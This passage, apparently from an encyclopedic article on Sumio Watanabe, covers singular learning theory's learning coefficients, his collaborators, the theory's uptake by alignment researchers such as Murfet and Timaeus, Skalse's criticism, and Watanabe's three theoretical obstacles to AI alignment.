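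One can check this value by counting directions. The product AB is zero if A is zero, if B is zero, or if B produces a single hidden signal that A maps to zero. Pairs of matrices of the last kind form a nine-dimensional set within the 16 dimensions. At a typical point of this set, the loss curves upward in the remaining seven directions, and half of seven is 3.5. If A is zero and B is unrestricted, the loss curves upward in eight directions, which gives 4. λ is the smaller of these values, 3.5.

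Networks with tanh units are harder, and Aoyagi found that they share a type of singularity with mixtures of bell curves and of binomial distributions. With one input, one output, H hidden units and a true output of zero, Aoyagi's formula becomes

λ = (k² + k + H)/(4k + 2),

where k is the whole-number part of √H. It gives 1/2 for one unit and 2/3 for two, the values that Watanabe found by direct resolution. With 100 units λ is only 5, although the network has 200 parameters and a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. At least in this simple case, λ grows like the square root of the number of units. In 2024 Aoyagi extended the work on linear networks from one hidden layer to many.

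Exact coefficients also have a practical use. Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer used them in the singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), an alternative to WBIC. Because λ depends on the unknown truth, sBIC solves a system of equations to account for it. Aoyagi reproduces their test on networks with a 10-by-15 map of true rank 5. In 200 simulations for each sample size, sBIC chose the rank correctly even when the samples were fairly small. However, sBIC requires the model's exact coefficients or at least an upper bound on λ, whereas WBIC needs neither.

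### Students and collaborators

Keisuke Yamazaki was Watanabe's colleague and co-author. KAKEN lists Yamazaki as co-investigator on the 2003–2006 grant and as an assistant in Watanabe's institute. The two studied normal mixtures, Bayesian networks, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models, often finding upper bounds on λ when they could not find exact values.

Kazuho Watanabe worked on *variational Bayes*, which reduces computation by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution. This replacement changes the free energy. For mixtures of bell curves, a joint 2006 paper gives the size of the change. Kazuho Watanabe is now a professor at Toyohashi University of Technology. The university's staff page, *Watanabe, Kazuho*, lists a doctorate from Tokyo Institute of Technology but no supervisor. Shinichi Nakajima analysed variational Bayes for linear networks with Sumio Watanabe.

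Naoki Hayashi first studied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller tables. Hayashi and Watanabe published an upper bound on its λ in 2017. In 2021 Hayashi, as sole author, gave the exact value for latent Dirichlet allocation, a model that sorts documents by topic. Shuya Nagayasu brought the theory closer to modern practice in a 2023 conference paper with Watanabe on deep convolutional networks, which are used for images. The paper covers networks with and without connections that skip layers, and they use the rectified linear unit instead of tanh. In 2022 Nagayasu and Watanabe had studied the free energy when different distributions tie for the best fit.

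Among the other co-authors, Kenji Nagata studied how to sample from singular posteriors, K. Sato solved the case of Poisson mixtures, and Takumi Watanabe solved the case of multinomial mixtures. The grant records list Aoyagi, Hayashi and Nagayasu only as co-authors, which does not prove that Sumio Watanabe taught them.

Researchers have since tried to make the coefficients easier to find or the criteria more accurate. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, written in Watanabe's old department, turns part of the algebra into a routine calculation. If each parameter is given a weight, the sum of the weights divided by the smallest weighted degree of any term in the loss is an upper bound on λ. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the weights that minimise this bound. Equal weights give the exact values for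 a²b² (2/4) and a² + b² (2/2), but for more complicated polynomials the method may give only a bound.

Watanabe's last grant at the university, from 2021 to 2023, was for making WBIC more precise. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, have since proposed a criterion meant to improve on both WBIC and sBIC.

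## Present role and views on AI alignment

In May 2024, a month after becoming professor emeritus of what is now Institute of Science Tokyo, Watanabe joined RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project as a visiting senior researcher. His main work from this period is the 2024 review paper, which he wrote for theoretical physicists and revised in March 2025. He dedicated it to the memory of Huzihiro Araki, who brought algebraic methods into statistical mechanics and quantum field theory in the 1960s. Most of the review summarises earlier work, but one part discusses a topic new to Watanabe, AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

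Watanabe still speaks to the field he founded. On 26 October 2026 he opened the Singular Learning Theory Days in Dresden with an online talk, "Singular Learning Theory: Foundations and Future Challenges". MPI-CBG's *Conference on singular learning theory*, a report by the host, the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics (MPI-CBG), gives the talk's title but not its content. The two-day meeting drew 45 researchers from eleven countries. According to MPI-CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days*, one of its aims was to clarify what the theory can contribute to present-day statistics and machine learning. Of the seven other invited talks, several dealt with computing learning coefficients and related invariants, one with fine-tuning large language models, and one, by Edmund Lau of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with alignment.

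### How alignment researchers took up the theory

The link to alignment came from outside Watanabe's group. Daniel Murfet described how it happened in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, had spent decades on algebraic geometry. Two things persuaded him that deep learning might have serious scientific content: AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and an early paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls in a regular way with more data and parameters. He opened Watanabe's 2009 book, thought that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, and put it away. He came back to it later, when those working on the theory were still mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators in Japan.

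In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2023), Wei, Murfet and colleagues presented the theory to deep-learning researchers, who had made little use of it. They warned against the Laplace approximation, which does not suit singular models because it replaces the posterior with a bell curve. Watanabe evidently liked the title, since he repeats "and that's good" in the review.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to Murfet to ask how the theory could apply to alignment. Murfet at first replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for that. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and watching AI systems improve. By mid-2023 he had proposed using the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training, much as a biologist studies how an embryo develops. He and others called this *developmental interpretability*.

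A two-week summit in Berkeley, from 19 June to 1 July 2023, brought the idea to a wider audience, with tutorials in the first week and research talks in the second. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, argued that progress on alignment probably requires understanding what knowledge an AI system contains and how it acquired it, though this would not be enough on its own. In an introduction from the same month, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Liam Carroll was more cautious, writing that Watanabe had proved the core theorems but that their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were "still speculative".

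Murfet and Jesse Hoogland helped found Timaeus, a research group that Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* describes as applying the theory to AI safety. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI to the early steam engine, which engineers built before they had the science to prevent disasters. Murfet has since left a tenured post to lead research at Timaeus.

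The group's main tool is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how freely the parameters can change near one particular setting without raising the loss much. Suppose a network has ten parameters and its loss near some point looks like a sum of eight squares. Two directions then leave the loss unchanged, and the local coefficient is 8/2 = 4, instead of the 10/2 = 5 it would be with ten squares. Murfet told Filan that his group used such tools on small language models of about three million parameters and found four or five stages of training, most of which showed little sign in the usual graph of loss over time.

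### Bayesian learning and gradient training

Companies train large networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule. This method keeps a single setting of the parameters and repeatedly moves it a short way in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Watanabe's theorems describe a whole posterior distribution as the number of observations grows, whereas the group at Timaeus studies how one setting changes as the number of training steps grows. In the interview with Filan, Murfet conceded that no rigorous argument connects the two. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, also grants that gradient descent need not find the parameters most probable under the posterior, but argues that the theory has still proved a useful guide in experiments.

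Joar Skalse, who attended the Berkeley summit, made the argument public in late 2023 with *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse did not think the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was a significant problem, because the two behave similarly in experiments. A commenter on the post thought the gap mattered much more than people realised. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) sometimes memorise their examples even though they can learn the general rule, and the commenter saw no way to explain this without treating gradient descent and Bayesian sampling as very different processes.

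Watanabe discusses only in passing how gradient descent relates to the posterior. In the review, Watanabe equates gradient descent plus random noise with the Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle jostled by heat. Such a process converges to the posterior if the noise has the right form and the process runs long enough. But the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples, and training usually stops well before it converges. The equation makes a connection between training and the posterior plausible but does not prove it.

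Limited data is a separate difficulty. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula is exact in the limit of infinite data, but points out that a large network has so many parameters that the error at any realistic sample size could be enormous. Murfet's group saw a mild version of this in experiments on a toy network, where the constant term that the formula leaves out was large enough to matter.

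Skalse's own objection concerned generalization. Networks can fit random labels, so they can represent many functions that match the training data but predict badly, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. Skalse argued that the theory cannot explain this, because a small learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. The post's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant function 1 and the curve x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1), and Skalse expected the model to favour complicated curves like x⁴.

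This example does not work. When terms share no parameters, their learning coefficients add, and a product takes the smallest learning coefficient among its factors. Each of the five polynomial coefficients therefore contributes 1/2, and λ is 5/2 whether the truth is 1 or x⁴. The multiplicity, which breaks the tie, is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the free energy is lower for the simpler function. But Skalse is right, as Murfet granted in the discussion, that somebody could build a machine in which the simpler function has the larger λ.

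*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores both the prior and the way parameters map to functions. The learning coefficient λ depends on both, and for a Bayesian machine λ/n directly describes generalization. Foré thought the real complaint was that deep-learning researchers want answers to other questions. Murfet separated two of these. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can predict well at all, which Murfet thought the theory came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular predict well on natural data, which the theory only turns into the question of why λ and the lowest reachable loss are small for those networks and data. Skalse agreed with this division.

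Foré is right about the definition of λ, but knowing the definition isn't enough to identify which machines have a small λ. That requires calculations for specific networks, like Aoyagi's, and these still cover only simple cases. Murfet thought the theory's value for now lay in understanding sudden changes during learning, and Skalse also expected it to help with that. Watanabe treats the same changes as a problem for alignment.

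### Three problems for alignment

Watanabe opens the review's discussion of alignment with I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1966 imagined an "ultra-intelligent machine" that could design even better machines. He speculates little himself, but writes that AI is developing so fast that it is hard to predict where it will take us, and that alignment needs opinions from every viewpoint. He also cites work by Murfet's group on the stages of training, so he and the group now draw on each other's work.

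He then names three problems that singularities cause: parameters without a definite role, priors that cannot represent knowledge, and sudden jumps in learning. All three come from the layered structure of neural networks. But layers also let a network approximate any continuous function efficiently, and the resulting singularities reduce the Bayesian generalization error, so designers who switched to a model without layers would lose both benefits.

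Watanabe concludes that inspecting a network's parameters cannot show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because many parameter settings produce identical predictions.

Watanabe explains that treating all settings with the same predictions as a single point fails at a singularity, because the space around the merged point generally has infinitely many dimensions. In the one-unit network a · tanh(bx), for example, the settings with output zero form a cross, which collapses into one point. If a then moves slightly away from zero while b stays fixed, the output changes in proportion to tanh(bx), and each positive value of b gives a different curve. No finite set of these curves can be combined to produce all the rest, so no finite list of coordinates describes the directions that lead away from the point.

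This is a strong argument against reading meaning into individual weights, but a weaker one against inspecting networks in general, because the weights together determine every output the network gives. Researchers can also look for structure shared by equivalent settings of the weights. Watanabe cites interpretability work that starts from the degeneracy of the loss, so he presumably does not regard interpretability as hopeless.

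Priors raise a similar difficulty. If a parameter has no definite meaning, nobody can hold beliefs about it in advance, as older textbooks assumed people could. Watanabe therefore treats the prior as part of the candidate model, as in his 2018 book. In practice, this often means a ridge or lasso prior, which favours parameters close to zero and whose strength the user sets by cross-validation or an information criterion. Tuning the prior this way is sensible for prediction because it lowers the expected error on data like the training data, but it does not address alignment because it takes no account of what the designer wants.

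Watanabe's remaining problem is that learning can jump, whereas in a regular model more data only brings growing confidence in one setting. For a singular model, Watanabe divides the parameter space into a finite number of regions. Each region k has a lowest loss L_k and its own learning coefficient λ_k, and its local free energy is approximately

F_k = nL_k + λ_k log n.

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F_k), so the region with the smallest F_k has nearly all the probability. As with the network sizes in the 2001 paper, this is a region with a small λ when there is little data, and a better-fitting region when there is more.

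Suppose region A has λ = 2 and a loss 0.01 above the lowest the model can achieve, while region B achieves the lowest loss but has λ = 10. Their local free energies are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about n = 7,100. The odds change abruptly around that point. On this formula, they are about 15,000 to 1 in favour of A at 6,000 observations and about 3,000 to 1 in favour of B at 8,000. The omitted terms can shift the crossover, and a constant difference of 5 in those terms between the two regions moves it by roughly 560 observations.

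Watanabe also notes that the region where the posterior concentrates is not always the one that predicts best. In the same two-region example, the generalization error within region k is about L_k + λ_k/n, so B predicts better than A once n passes 800. But the posterior remains concentrated on A until n reaches about 7,100. When it shifts to B, the error falls from about 0.0103 to 0.0014.

Watanabe writes that such jumps make it hard to diagnose whether learning has gone wrong. A healthy learning process can look as abrupt as a faulty one. In the example, someone examining the machine at 6,000 observations would have studied region A in detail and learned very little about the machine at 8,000. Mathematically, the jump is a phase transition of the same type as water freezing or iron becoming magnetic, in which a system changes state because another state now has lower free energy. Watanabe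 leaves open whether brains do anything similar.

In a mixture model, the statistician often chooses a Dirichlet prior for the groups' shares of the data, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors equal shares. Changing that setting, like adding data, can move the posterior to a distant part of the parameter space with a different learning coefficient.

Skalse had called the theory's reliance on infinite data uninteresting, because every well-behaved learner eventually predicts well. Watanabe partly answers this with his argument about jumps, which concerns learning from finite data. He stresses that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network, so more data may always bring further jumps. Vaintrob's objection still applies to the numbers, because the simple formula may badly misplace a jump when the network is very large. According to the review's abstract, researchers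 are now building a theoretical foundation for alignment on algebraic learning theory, but Watanabe provides a precise account of three obstacles and a workaround for the one about priors.

In a one-sentence note on his website, Watanabe calls it an illusion to think that people can express their values precisely as a function. He gives no argument there. Many alignment methods train a model to maximise a reward function, a numerical score that stands in for what people want. If Watanabe is right, such a score can only approximate what they want.

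Neither the review nor the home page contains an estimate of the risk of human extinction, a predicted date for advanced AI or a position on regulation. Watanabe quotes Good's speculation about ultra-intelligent machines without saying whether he expects it to come true.
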